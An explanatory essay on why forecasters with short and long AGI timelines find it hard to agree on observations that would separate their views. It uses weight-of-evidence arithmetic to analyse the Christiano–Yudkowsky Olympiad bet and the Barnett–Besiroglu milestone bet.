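# Why short- and long-timeline AI forecasters struggle to name observations that would separate them

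## What it takes for an observation to separate two forecasts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports expert forecasts of its arrival ranging from a couple of years away to more than two decades away. Forecasters have struggled to find an event in the next year or two that one side expects and the other does not, even though they mostly watch the same industry. Several have tried, usually by looking for a bet, as the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky did in 2021. To explain the difficulty, we need to know what these forecasts contain and how to measure how far a single event favours one over another.

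### Timelines as distributions

A forecaster's "timeline" sounds like a date, but the date is a summary of a probability distribution: some chance of arrival this year, some chance next year, and so on, usually with a long tail. Surveys collect the distribution in pieces. In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, researchers gave three pairs of a year and a probability for a milestone, and analysts then fitted a continuous curve to each response, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

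When someone mentions "a two-year timeline", they probably mean a median, the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Anyone who gives some probability to AGI never arriving can't quote a mean arrival date, because it wouldn't be finite, according to *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* (2026). Others quote the mode, the single most likely year, which tends to be earlier than the median. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that several newspapers had misreported how far its views had moved by comparing its old mode with a newer median-based figure.

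The philosopher Toby Ord discusses two forecasts in *Broad Timelines* (2026). One is by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a well-known short-timeline forecaster in the sense that he expects AGI sooner than most of the people he argues with. He forecasts when AI will match or beat the best human experts in almost every kind of mental work. His probabilities peak in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and he gives a 10% chance of arrival within a year and a 10% chance that it takes more than 25 years. The other forecast is Ord's own, for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of technological progress. His median is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years.

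Kokotajlo gives about a 10% chance that the event they are forecasting will happen in the next twelve months. Ord gives a lower chance, since he puts only a tenth of his probability on the first three years. Although their medians are eight years apart, both think it at least 90% likely that the year will pass without the event happening.

A median doesn't determine how the probability before it is spread, so two forecasts can be close for the early years and diverge later. Forecasts also shift while staying wide. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland gave a 10% chance that AI would be able to replace a leading company's entire coding staff by mid-2027, and a 10% chance that this would take until after 2085. By April 2026 the AI Futures Project had moved Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone from late 2029 to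 mid-2028. It moved Lifland's median by a similar amount, which is a large revision for a median but small compared with the nearly sixty years between his 2027 and 2085 dates.

A timeline also contains no probabilities for events along the way, such as test scores, revenue or hiring. Two people can expect the same test scores, revenue and hiring next year and disagree about what they will lead to. In the 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines*, three forecasters gave medians of 4, 13 and 40 years for how long it would be until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Ord reproduces their probability curves and notes how much the curves overlap.

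### What people want from a bet

The economist Bryan Caplan, in Bet On It's *The Silence of the Bets*, defends bets as a very good way to discover what people really think and who is right. Bets can help before any money changes hands, because the two sides have to agree on what they are betting about. Caplan's example in Bet On It's *Truth Serum* is Paul Ehrlich, a biologist famous for predicting ecological disaster, who with Stephen Schneider offered the economist Julian Simon 15 bets. Caplan found that the list made mild, specific claims without Ehrlich's usual hyperbole.

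Bets also leave a record of how well each forecaster did. Hanson (1990), in *Could Gambling Save Science*, proposed a market in which scientists would formally stake their reputations on disputed questions. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Gambling on Science* (2005), he imagined academics backing their claims with at least token bets while someone kept statistics on their results. The prospect of losing may also improve the claims. In Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs*, the economist Alex Tabarrok calls a bet a tax on bullshit and expects it to reduce the supply of bullshit, because people who might have to pay think more carefully first.

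Betting records are hard to interpret, though. Caplan at one point had won all 23 of his bets. A reader commenting on the blog post *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment* objected that nobody knew how many bets Caplan had turned down, and another comment attributed the streak to backing the status quo against silly claims. Tabarrok describes a bettor whose bets revealed nothing about his beliefs because he had arranged offsetting positions so that he could not lose. Tabarrok thinks this is unusual, since most private bets can't be hedged in a market.

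Some predictions on the Ehrlich list had a different weakness, which was that Simon's side expected them too. One concerned firewood. Caplan points out that wealthy people burn almost none, so growing prosperity would also produce a decline. Settling that bet could have left open whether the world was getting better or worse.

### Weighing the evidence

The statistician I. J. Good worked on this problem for decades, having met it at Bletchley Park, where Alan Turing used the same measure to help break the German navy's Enigma cipher. The starting point is the likelihood ratio:

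likelihood ratio = (probability the first view gave to what happened) ÷ (probability the second view gave to what happened)

By Bayes's theorem, multiplying the odds of the first view against the second by this ratio gives the new odds. Good (1985), in *Weight of Evidence*, takes the logarithm, so that evidence adds up like weights on a pair of scales. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit:

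weight of evidence in bits = log₂(likelihood ratio)

One bit of evidence doubles the odds. Moving from even odds to 10 to 1 takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Turing's team used a smaller unit, the deciban, which is about a third of a bit, or a likelihood ratio of roughly 5 to 4. I. J. Good thought this was about the smallest weight of evidence people can perceive.

Good illustrates the measure with a die that is either fair or loaded to show a six one time in three. A six is twice as probable if the die is loaded, so each six adds one bit of evidence for loading. A roll other than six has probability 2/3 on the loaded die and 5/6 on the fair one, a ratio of 4/5, so it subtracts about a third of a bit. Anyone testing the die will see both kinds of roll and will want to know how fast the total evidence grows.

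That rate is the expected evidence: the weight of each outcome, averaged according to how probable the outcome is. For a yes-or-no question to which the first forecaster gives probability p and the second gives q, it is

expected evidence = p × log₂(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

This is the average number of bits of evidence the question will give in the first forecaster's favour if p is the right probability. Swapping p and q gives the figure for the second forecaster, which may be different. Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is never negative, a result Good credits to Turing in 1941, and it is zero only when the two forecasters agree. So when they disagree, the evidence on average favours the forecaster whose probability is right, although any single answer can favour the other.

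### Two forecasters and one question

Suppose Anna gives an event a 60% chance and Ben gives it 50%. If the event happens, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2, or 0.26 bits of evidence for Anna's forecast. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, or 0.32 bits for Ben's. Both amounts are below one deciban, which by Good's rule of thumb is roughly the smallest weight of evidence a person can perceive.

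The expected evidence is smaller still, because the evidence from the two outcomes mostly cancels out. If Anna is right, it is 0.6 × 0.263 − 0.4 × 0.322, or about 0.029 bits per question. Moving an onlooker from even odds to 10 to 1 in Anna's favour takes 3.32 bits, which would require about 114 independent questions of this kind on average.

Even 114 questions may not be enough. If Anna's 60% were exactly right on all of them, the combined evidence would still fall short of 10 to 1 about half the time, and it would favour Ben about one time in eight. *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence* (Good, 2003) gives the general rule that when many small weights of evidence add up to a roughly normal distribution, its variance is twice its mean (in natural-logarithm units). Good called this "perhaps the most terrifying theorem in mathematics", because with so wide a spread a body of evidence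 will quite often favour the wrong side.

Anna and Ben could still bet. If Anna pays Ben 55 cents in return for a dollar if the event happens, each expects to gain 5 cents. The bet would be sensible for both, but they would learn almost nothing from the result about whose view of the world is better.

Now suppose Anna gives 90% and Ben gives 10%. Whichever way the question comes out, the likelihood ratio is 9 to 1, or 3.17 bits, in favor of the forecaster who was on the right side. The expected evidence is 0.9 × 3.17 − 0.1 × 3.17, about 2.5 bits. A single answer is nearly enough to separate the two forecasts, and two answers favoring the same forecaster would bring the odds to 81 to 1.

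| Anna and Ben's probabilities | Bits for Anna if it happens | Bits for Ben if it does not | Expected evidence if Anna is right (bits) | Questions needed for 10 to 1, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% and 50% | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.007 | about 460 |
| 60% and 50% | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.029 | about 114 |
| 75% and 25% | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0.79 | about 4 |
| 90% and 10% | 3.17 | 3.17 | 2.54 | 1 or 2 |

When two forecasts are close, the evidence expected from each question shrinks with the square of the gap between them, so halving the gap from ten percentage points to five quadruples the number of questions needed to tell them apart.

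The count also assumes that the questions are independent. When they are not, Good's rule is that each new piece of evidence counts only for what it adds beyond the earlier pieces, so using the same evidence again adds nothing. Twenty questions about scores on similar tests could be worth little more than one question if a single successful new method would raise all the scores together.

### Three conditions

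A separating observation is an event that can play the same role for two real forecasters as the 90% and 10% question does for Anna and Ben. It is useful only if the two give it clearly different probabilities, the answer comes early enough to matter, and both agree beforehand on what will count as a yes or a no.

A surprising event separates two forecasts only if they gave it different probabilities. Suppose Anna and Ben both give an event 5% and it happens. Both are surprised, but the likelihood ratio is 1, so the event provides zero bits of evidence for either forecast over the other. Good cites a 1942 argument by Berkson that an improbable result is no evidence against a hypothesis unless some alternative would have made it more probable. An event to which Anna gave 10% and Ben 1% would also surprise them both, but it would provide 3.3 bits of evidence in favor of Anna's forecast. An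 event that surprises them equally cannot settle the argument between their two views, but it can still matter a good deal, since it may lead both of them to look for a third view that would have predicted it.

Kokotajlo's and Ord's forecasts barely differ over the coming year but diverge over a longer period. Kokotajlo gives even odds by 2030, while Ord gives about one chance in five within five years. Setting aside their different definitions, a question about that whole period would separate them much better, but its answer may come too late to be useful. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the events are upon us, when only the bluntest responses will be left. Uneventful years before then would also provide some evidence, but it would accumulate slowly.

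Even the central term, AGI, is hard to agree on. OpenAI's definition, quoted by Hastings-Woodhouse, is "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves room to argue over "most". In February 2026, a piece in *Nature* argued that existing AI systems already qualify as AGI. Ord would set the bar higher but concedes that this is debatable. If two people had bet on the arrival of "AGI" without defining it, both could now claim to be winning.

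Precise wording also has a drawback. A commenter on Ord's essay complained that people would argue for years about whether the world had crossed thresholds such as AI being able to take over from humanity, and asked for something measurable. Ord answered that a measurable threshold requires a second forecast of how it relates to what people care about, and that its result can depend on details nobody cares about. A bet on AI replacing 99% of remote jobs might depend on the last 1%, perhaps jobs that people reserve for humans because of legal responsibility or personal relationships. Both sides could accept that wording in advance and still find that the result had little to do with their disagreement.

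## Christiano and Yudkowsky look for a bet, 2021 to 2025

In the autumn of 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky looked for a question that would meet these three conditions. They mainly disagreed about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano expected several years of obvious warning, and Yudkowsky expected very little. They also disagreed about timelines. Christiano gave a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, while under Yudkowsky's model the world could start ending in 2025. Over several long text chats and a comment thread, they agreed on one bet, about a mathematics contest for school students, and the result came in July 2025.

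### Two pictures of takeoff

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and Christiano put the actual rate in 2021 at 3 or 4%. He argued that before anyone can build an AI that transforms everything, someone can build a slightly worse one that would still be worth a great deal of money. Investors would notice, so the most powerful systems would come from a crowded industry that had already spent enormous sums. He imagined AI making the whole field's research twice as fast, then twice as fast again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that.

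Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section on 14 September, and he and Christiano then argued about it in the chat published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. One of his reasons was that governments and companies adopt new things slowly. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the remaining delay was bureaucratic, so an AI that did the design in an hour would hardly affect the economy. He also thought that some processes have thresholds. In a nuclear pile, a chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to 0.999 more, but keeps growing if it leads to 1.001. He thought an AI able to improve itself might cross a similar threshold, and that the prototype that did so might come from a poorly funded part of the field, as the Wright brothers' aircraft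 had.

These pictures differ enormously about the last few years before superhuman AI. Christiano wanted something he could check sooner, partly because Yudkowsky kept writing that events had contradicted gradualists' expectations. Yudkowsky's favourite example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Christiano did not find AlphaGo very surprising, and he thought people should claim credit for being right only if they had made a prediction beforehand.

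### The September search

Christiano's first concrete offer concerned Codex, OpenAI's new programming model. He expected its income to climb quickly to a starting point below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky thought he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it made a massive leap in two years. He considered betting on "literally anything else" against Christiano's smooth curve. But stagnation would have surprised Christiano no more than it would Yudkowsky. They disagreed only about large upward jumps, and they couldn't settle how to score one. A jump in the technology might not show up in income, because programmers might be slow to adopt a much better tool, or competition might keep the sellers' income low while their customers gained a great deal.

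They did disagree widely about economic growth. Christiano thought it very likely that the world economy would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe, and Yudkowsky thought this would be hard to achieve. Christiano would win if such a year came, but Yudkowsky could win only if the world ended first. As Christiano pointed out, "you don't get to win until doom", so there was no date by which Yudkowsky could collect.

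Other predictions did not lead to bets because only one of the two had a view. Christiano expected Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to lose its large markup and fall behind other companies with a stake in AI. Yudkowsky had no opinion about Nvidia's share price and suggested that readers should simply be impressed if Christiano beat the market. Christiano agreed, on condition that Yudkowsky would not claim afterwards that the outcome had proved Yudkowsky right.

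A week later Ajeya Cotra, who also forecasts AI progress, joined them for a second attempt. In the transcript, the three spend well over an hour looking for predictions to bet on. Cotra thought there had to be one, because Yudkowsky's earlier bet with Bryan Caplan implied strong views about timing. She reasoned that he and Christiano should therefore disagree about something before 2030. Christiano offered to bet on benchmark scores, robotics, wages, the size of industries or the price of computing, and said Yudkowsky could pick the topic. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't think he knew numbers.

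Yudkowsky did offer one general prediction, that AI would take less and less time to go from just managing a narrow task to beating the best humans at it. AI had done this faster in Go than in chess. Christiano also expected the next such transitions to take years rather than decades. Yudkowsky expected that someone would collect the past durations, he would say they were shortening as he had predicted, and Christiano would extrapolate the same shortening. Cotra proposed a more definite subject for a bet, MATH, a benchmark of competition-style mathematics problems. Yudkowsky wouldn't bet on it until he knew that Christiano's trend line differed from the one he would have used himself.

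Yudkowsky's more interesting idea was a kind of insurance, a bet on many trends at once. In 2015 he could not have said that Go in particular would break above its trend, but he thought that some trends would. He wanted the bet to be cheap because Christiano seemed to expect smooth progress. Christiano was willing to sell at whatever price he thought fair, but Cotra noted that nothing in Christiano's view implied that jumps were rarer than the market believed. The bet would also have needed some measure of how often trends break upward. Christiano said they would have a bet as soon as Yudkowsky gave him one, but they didn't find one that day.

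The widest gap they found was over spending. Yudkowsky thought that if a single AGI project cost more than $50 billion, an onlooker should begin to suspect, weakly, that Christiano was right. He guessed that a cost of $10 trillion would be perhaps 20 times as likely on Christiano's view as on his own. A likelihood ratio of 20, or 4.3 bits, is more than enough to move someone from even odds to 10 to 1. But Christiano's figure of about $10 trillion covered the whole effort of building transformative AI, including the chips, factories and data centres. By the time anyone had spent that much, little time would be left to use the evidence.

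Several other candidates also came too late. A factory that could build a copy of itself would have been good evidence for Christiano, but he did not expect one before the four-year doubling had begun. Christiano then suggested an AI that could convince skilled judges in a competently run Turing test that it was human, but that had little economic value. He thought this would not happen before the doubling, and Yudkowsky did not expect it before the end of the world, so it could not separate them.

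They finished the day on the design of AI models. Both thought that GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, didn't really understand what was going on, and that later models would. Yudkowsky expected this to take a big architectural innovation, while Christiano expected larger models and routine adjustments to be enough. To see whether they could tell a big innovation from a routine adjustment, Christiano listed possible changes and Yudkowsky rated them as large or small. Christiano observed that, by those ratings, researchers were already making large changes more than once a year. The next important model was therefore nearly certain to contain one, whoever was right about what mattered, so a bet on that wouldn't have separated their views. Yudkowsky said he was running out of energy, and they stopped.

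### Two more attempts in November

The next candidate was an already published result. A program called EfficientZero had learned Atari video games from 100,000 frames of play. Its predecessor, DeepMind's MuZero, had used 200 million frames to reach what looked like a higher level. On 3 November Yudkowsky wrote that the result, if true, struck him as "straight-up falsifying Paul's view", at least as applied to current AI. Chats between Christiano, Yudkowsky and several colleagues over the next few days show how that conclusion failed.

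The two frame counts differ by a factor of 2,000, but they aren't directly comparable. The writer Gwern Branwen estimated that MuZero's more efficient version would have needed about four times as many frames as EfficientZero to reach the same performance. Christiano guessed that the field had improved about fourfold and then twofold in the two preceding years, so another fourfold gain looked ordinary. He also doubted that DeepMind had tried very hard to make its systems learn from so few frames. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with Cotra, asked whether a fourfold gain had ever been enough to threaten Christiano's view, and Yudkowsky agreed that it wasn't. DeepMind then published similar results of its own, so it no longer looked as though a small outside team had overtaken it.

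Christiano argued that he should get credit whenever an apparent shock turned out to be boring. Yudkowsky broadly agreed and told him, "you win a Bayes point". This is the closest thing to a resolved disagreement in the 2021 transcripts, but nobody can say how large the point was, because neither man had written down a probability before the details came in. Christiano estimated how surprised he would have been, mostly between 10% and 20%, only after he had read the paper.

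They also tried to forecast 2024. Yudkowsky asked whether he would be able to hire an artist who spoke no English and talk to them almost seamlessly through a machine translator. Christiano's median forecast was real-time translation about as good as a fairly skilled bilingual could type, with Google well ahead and total revenue of perhaps tens of millions of dollars a year. Yudkowsky also expected good translation and small profits. He was less certain who would build the best product, but their central forecasts were nearly the same. Christiano gave Tesla a one-in-three chance of succeeding at self-driving cars by 2024, and Yudkowsky gave no figure.

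### What each man thought had gone wrong

In a comment beneath the first transcript, Yudkowsky explained why a bet was hard to find. He described his own scenario as business as usual until the world abruptly started to end, and Christiano's as smooth growth that continued until it ended the world. Both knew the methods of superforecasters, people with unusually good records on short-range questions, and would extrapolate straight lines while those were available. They also followed different subjects. Yudkowsky cared much less than Christiano about how much money went into chip companies, and had never tried to become an expert on it.

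Christiano accepted that he and Yudkowsky might agree about everything until AGI, though he doubted it. He objected that if their views gave the same probabilities for the next five years, then neither five uneventful years nor the past could count in Yudkowsky's favour. Christiano expected to do better on ordinary forecasts because he believed his view drew on facts about investment and technology that also bore on them. If Yudkowsky's view of AGI had no connection to any near-term question, Christiano thought that was an important asymmetry between them.

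In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander (2022) wrote that Christiano believed in steady growth and Yudkowsky in steady growth until sudden death, and that "these worlds look the same until you are dead". Alexander thought Christiano had the better argument, but readers seem to have moved toward Yudkowsky. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability of a four-year doubling coming first fell by about 4% after the debate, to 69%. In a small survey on a scale from 1 for Christiano to 9 for Yudkowsky, the median answer moved from 5 to 7.

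### The Olympiad bet

After two months of searching, Christiano and Yudkowsky found a disagreement they could write down. It concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students. Some AI researchers had proposed a "grand challenge" of building a system that could win a gold medal there. In the comments on the transcripts, Yudkowsky mentioned that he would not be surprised if AI solved a string of theorem-proving problems in 2023 and met the challenge in 2024. Christiano would be surprised, and gave this about a 1% chance.

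Both then had to work out their own probabilities. The Metaculus forecast was about 8% for the challenge being met by 2025, and Yudkowsky doubled that to at least 16%. Christiano first said 4%, then looked up old contests and found that in some years a student could win gold by solving only four of the six problems. Because that made a lucky year more likely, he raised his figure to 8%. Others in the thread wanted an outcome to which Yudkowsky gave more than 50%. He expected it to be very hard to find anything in the next five years that he put at 75% and Christiano at 25%.

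They had also looked for a bet that went the other way, on something Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and Christiano did not. In a comment on Christiano (2022), *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Yudkowsky listed three things that he had thought belonged more in Christiano's world than in his own:

- **Ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year.** Christiano didn't expect many programmers ever to earn that much, so this was a mistake about his view.
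- **$10 trillion spent on training one AI model.** Christiano thought this would come only after humanity had already faced the main danger from AI, and he assumed Yudkowsky also expected such sums eventually.
- **The world economy doubling in four years before the world ends.** Christiano was happy to bet on this one, but Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending, and the payout would come just before the end.

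Christiano wrote in a footnote that they had looked for a clean disagreement of that kind and found none that would resolve "before the end of days". The Olympiad bet therefore gave only Yudkowsky the chance to be right about something his opponent thought very unlikely.

Christiano wrote down the terms in February 2022. The main question was whether an AI built before the contest could win gold at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, under the time limits and other conditions of the grand challenge. They dropped the challenge's open-source requirement, which Yudkowsky thought was a foolish obstacle. Silver or bronze would not count, and Christiano thought those much more likely than gold, at perhaps 20%.

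Separately, Christiano gave only a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem in any of those years. He would have preferred to choose the hardest problem after seeing the exam, but he committed to a rule. He would use problem 6, unless it was geometry, or unless problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, in which case he would use problem 3. Combinatorics problems, which are about counting and arranging things, often need a new kind of argument, and Christiano expected that to be especially hard for machines. He considered this prediction closer to what he really believed, because a gold medal could depend on a lucky set of questions. Yudkowsky never gave a probability for it.

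The gold bet can be analysed in the same way as the questions about Anna and Ben. Yudkowsky gave a gold medal a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so a gold would yield log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08), or exactly 1 bit, in Yudkowsky's favour. The absence of a gold would yield log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84), or about 0.13 bits, in Christiano's favour, which Christiano had himself calculated as an eighth of a bit.

On Yudkowsky's own figure, the expected evidence was

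0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.131 ≈ 0.05 bits.

On average, it would take about 67 independent questions like this to move an onlooker from even odds to 10 to 1, or about 80 if Christiano's 8% was right. The bet had taken months to find, and it could be expected to provide slightly more evidence than the question to which Anna gave 60% and Ben 50%.

Christiano encouraged Yudkowsky to give a higher probability, which would have raised the stakes. If Yudkowsky had said one in three, he would have gained about 2 bits if there was a gold medal and lost almost half a bit if there wasn't. Yudkowsky did not change his estimate.

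### What Christiano said he would conclude

Before the contests, Christiano also wrote down rough guesses of how a gold medal would change his broader forecasts. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard (sudden) takeoff from 30% to 50%. The first change doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3, so it is also worth 1 bit. The second is worth about 1.2 bits.

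Those announcements imply that Christiano would have learned much less from a failure than from a gold medal, which he thought very unlikely. If a gold medal had an 8% chance and would take him from 25% to 40%, its absence should take him down to only about 24%, since the two results, weighted by their probabilities, must average to his starting point. His probability of a hard takeoff would fall from 30% to about 28%.

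Christiano thought the bet would teach him little about the subjects of the September chats. He described it as mostly a test of an intuition about a field he had never worked in. It bore little on deep facts about intelligence, because he thought he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. It didn't test how well trends can be extrapolated, because there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. Few people had invested in automated theorem-proving, so a leap there would show little about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields. Proving theorems also made little money, so the result would not show whether investors pour money into economically important AI before a takeoff. Christiano believed that other questions did bear on these subjects, but he and Yudkowsky hadn't managed to find one they disagreed on.

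Christiano had first suggested that, after a gold medal, observers should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as they gave him. A commenter thought this far too strong and proposed a factor closer to 1.05, or about 0.07 bits. Christiano largely agreed and moved his suggestion to a footnote. The bet compared a few hours of Christiano's thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, whereas the formal calculation is based on treating each percentage as the considered output of a whole view of AI.

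### The 2025 result

In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems solved four of the six Olympiad problems, enough for a silver medal, but this earned Yudkowsky nothing under the terms of the bet.

Shortly before the 2025 results, Christiano explained in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* how he would settle the bet. He wanted a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July had fully solved enough problems for gold. The proofs could be in ordinary language or in a computer-checkable formal system. The AI could generate many attempts but had to choose a single proof to submit, and there would be no partial credit. Within days OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a system that had completely solved five problems, scoring 35 out of 42 points, exactly the threshold for gold. A commenter on Christiano's post reported that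 the market had resolved to yes, with Christiano confirming.

Christiano's prediction about the hardest problem did better. In 2024 problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, so his rule selected problem 3 as the hardest. The DeepMind systems failed on problem 3 but solved problem 6, which only five human contestants had managed. Without the exception for algebra, the rule would have selected problem 6, and the result would have counted against Christiano. In 2025 problem 6 was combinatorics, so the rule selected it, and neither gold-winning system solved it. Christiano had given a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, and this did not happen in either contest. The outcome doesn't favor either man's view over the other's, because Yudkowsky had not offered a rival probability.

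A former medallist who had served on the jury of a similar competition anticipated this pattern quite closely in a 2022 comment, warning that a gold medal might show less than Christiano hoped. On a set of questions like the one from 2015, a specialised program might score 35 points without coming close to solving the combinatorics problem at the end. The 2025 winners were general language models rather than specialised programs, which makes their achievement more impressive, but they also scored 35 and missed that kind of problem.

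Christiano and Yudkowsky had bet on whether an AI would reach the gold threshold by 2025, which both had thought improbable. The 2025 medals won Yudkowsky his 1 bit, but there is a good case that they added little to what mathematicians already knew about how capable the systems were. The systems did not solve problem 6, which was much harder than the other five and which very few human contestants solved. A system that could barely solve those five would have got the same score as one that only just failed on the sixth, so the contest could not distinguish between systems in the range where a measurement would have been most useful.

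Someone who had simply expected AI to be good at mathematics would have done better than either of them. Soon after Christiano published the terms, one trader reported pushing the prediction market's probability down from 58% to 40%. On the gold medal, Christiano's forecast scored 2.6 bits worse than a 50% forecast would have, and Yudkowsky's scored 1.6 bits worse. Both gaps are larger than the 1-bit gap between the two men's scores. After the result, one commenter wrote that they had lost track of which models had generated the disagreement.

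Christiano had also said in advance that he would update in the same direction, but "somewhat" less, if AI won gold in only some of the four years and could not solve the hardest problems. The only gold came in the last eligible contest, and the selected problem remained unsolved. By his rule, the result alone should have left him below 40% for transformative AI by 2040 and below 50% for a hard takeoff.

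## Two bets on lists of tasks

The Olympiad bet depended on one contest, so an unusually easy or hard set of six problems could have decided it. That kind of luck matters less in a bet on how many tasks from a list AI can do by a given date. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who expected AGI later than many people around them did, offered such a bet in April 2022. In December 2024, Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known sceptic of generative AI, agreed on another with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected fast progress.

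### Barnett and Besiroglu's seven milestones

The 2022 offer was a reply to a post on the online forum LessWrong. The post's author gave a better than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years, and urged leaders of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk, to raise the alarm. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu called this strongly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of seven events would happen before the deadline. Barnett later reviewed the list and was shocked at how badly he had reasoned about almost every item.

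| Milestone | What had to happen | Barnett's later comment |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | Over 80% on every subject | Guessing earns 25%, so 80% would not show great competence |
| Computing power | One training run using over 10^30 operations, or costing $1 billion at cloud prices | The existing trend would get there in about 3.5 years |
| MATH, competition-style problems | Over 90% without a calculator | About 80% of the problems needed only routine methods |
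| APPS, programming problems | Over 80% of the competition-level problems right at the first attempt | Wrong programs could pass the tests |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | A gold medal, on Christiano's terms | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| Washing dishes | A robot that does the whole job with under 1% errors, in less than 120% of a person's time | Still thought they had been right |
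| Tesla's self-driving | Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime |

The bet had two versions. The first was at even odds and ran to 1 January 2026. The second ran to 1 January 2030 and required the other side to risk $3 for every $1 from Barnett and Besiroglu, so it made sense only for someone who saw at least a 75% chance that two or more of the events would happen.

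### Who accepted and who declined

Two people took the bet. Tomás B. accepted the 2026 version, with $500 on each side, and Nathan Helm-Burger accepted the 2030 version, risking $1,500 to win $500. Another reader later offered to take the 2030 version on the condition that a deliberate slowdown by the major AI companies would cancel the bet. Someone asked whether OpenAI's months of testing GPT-4 before release would count as a slowdown, and the reader wasn't sure.

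Several people who were worried about short timelines declined to bet. One roughly agreed with the original post but pointed out that believing something is 30% likely doesn't commit anyone to a bet that requires more than 70% confidence. The milestones were easier to reach than dangerous AI, so he gave them a higher probability, but he saw no reason to make it that much higher.

Others objected to the payment terms. Money may be worth little after AGI arrives, and a winner of the 2030 version would have tied up his stake for almost eight years for a 33% return, which is under 4% a year. Commenters suggested copying Bryan Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky about the end of the world, in which Caplan paid at the start and Yudkowsky would repay him with winnings if the world still existed in 2030. Barnett and Besiroglu had offered to replace the long bet with a series of two-year contracts.

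Barnett and the original poster, who had by then retracted his post, also disagreed about what short timelines predict. Barnett thought all seven tasks would be trivial for an AGI and very easy for an AI a few steps short of one. He said he would be baffled if AGI could be imminent while AI still couldn't drive, wash dishes or do mathematics word problems. The original poster had imagined an AI that was extremely good at software engineering but understood the physical world not much better than existing systems did. He thought only MMLU and APPS were likely in that scenario, and a robot's failure to wash dishes would have been little evidence about the danger he had in mind.

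Some critics argued that the offer conceded too much, because even odds on two of these milestones within four years already amounted to a short timeline. Barnett replied that he saw a huge gap between AI doing well on benchmarks and AI having a large effect on the economy. He had chosen benchmarks because people could accept them as signs of progress whether they expected a sudden takeoff or a gradual one.

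Barnett also thought he would probably lose the 2030 version, but he took the bet because the odds made it worthwhile if he had at least a 25% chance of winning. So he and Helm-Burger bet against each other on something they both thought more likely than not. If Barnett thought there was at least a 50% chance that two or more milestones would arrive, their arrival could provide at most 1 bit of evidence for Helm-Burger's view over his, even if Helm-Burger had been certain they would arrive.

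### An early concession

In June 2022 Google announced Minerva, a language model that scored over 50% on MATH. Barnett had relied on other people's descriptions of the benchmark and a few published examples. He now downloaded the problems, read them, and found that many were routine. The previous best score, 6.9%, had made the benchmark look hard, but it came from a version of GPT-2, already an old and small model. Barnett lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to about 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet. Those are the break-even points, so he no longer had a reason to prefer his side of either bet.

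By November 2022 he thought he would probably lose. In a comment on the Manifold prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, he wrote that extending past trends would have predicted a loss unless progress slowed a lot. He conceded on 16 March 2023, and Besiroglu conceded that December.

Neither had to pay so soon. GPT-4 had just come out and averaged well above 80% on MMLU, but the bet required 80% on every subject, and Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 might not have met that condition. But he was tired of the argument and didn't look forward to "years of people declaring victory early". In February 2025, traders on Manifold gave the pair an 8% chance of winning on the original 2026 terms and 2% on the 2030 terms.

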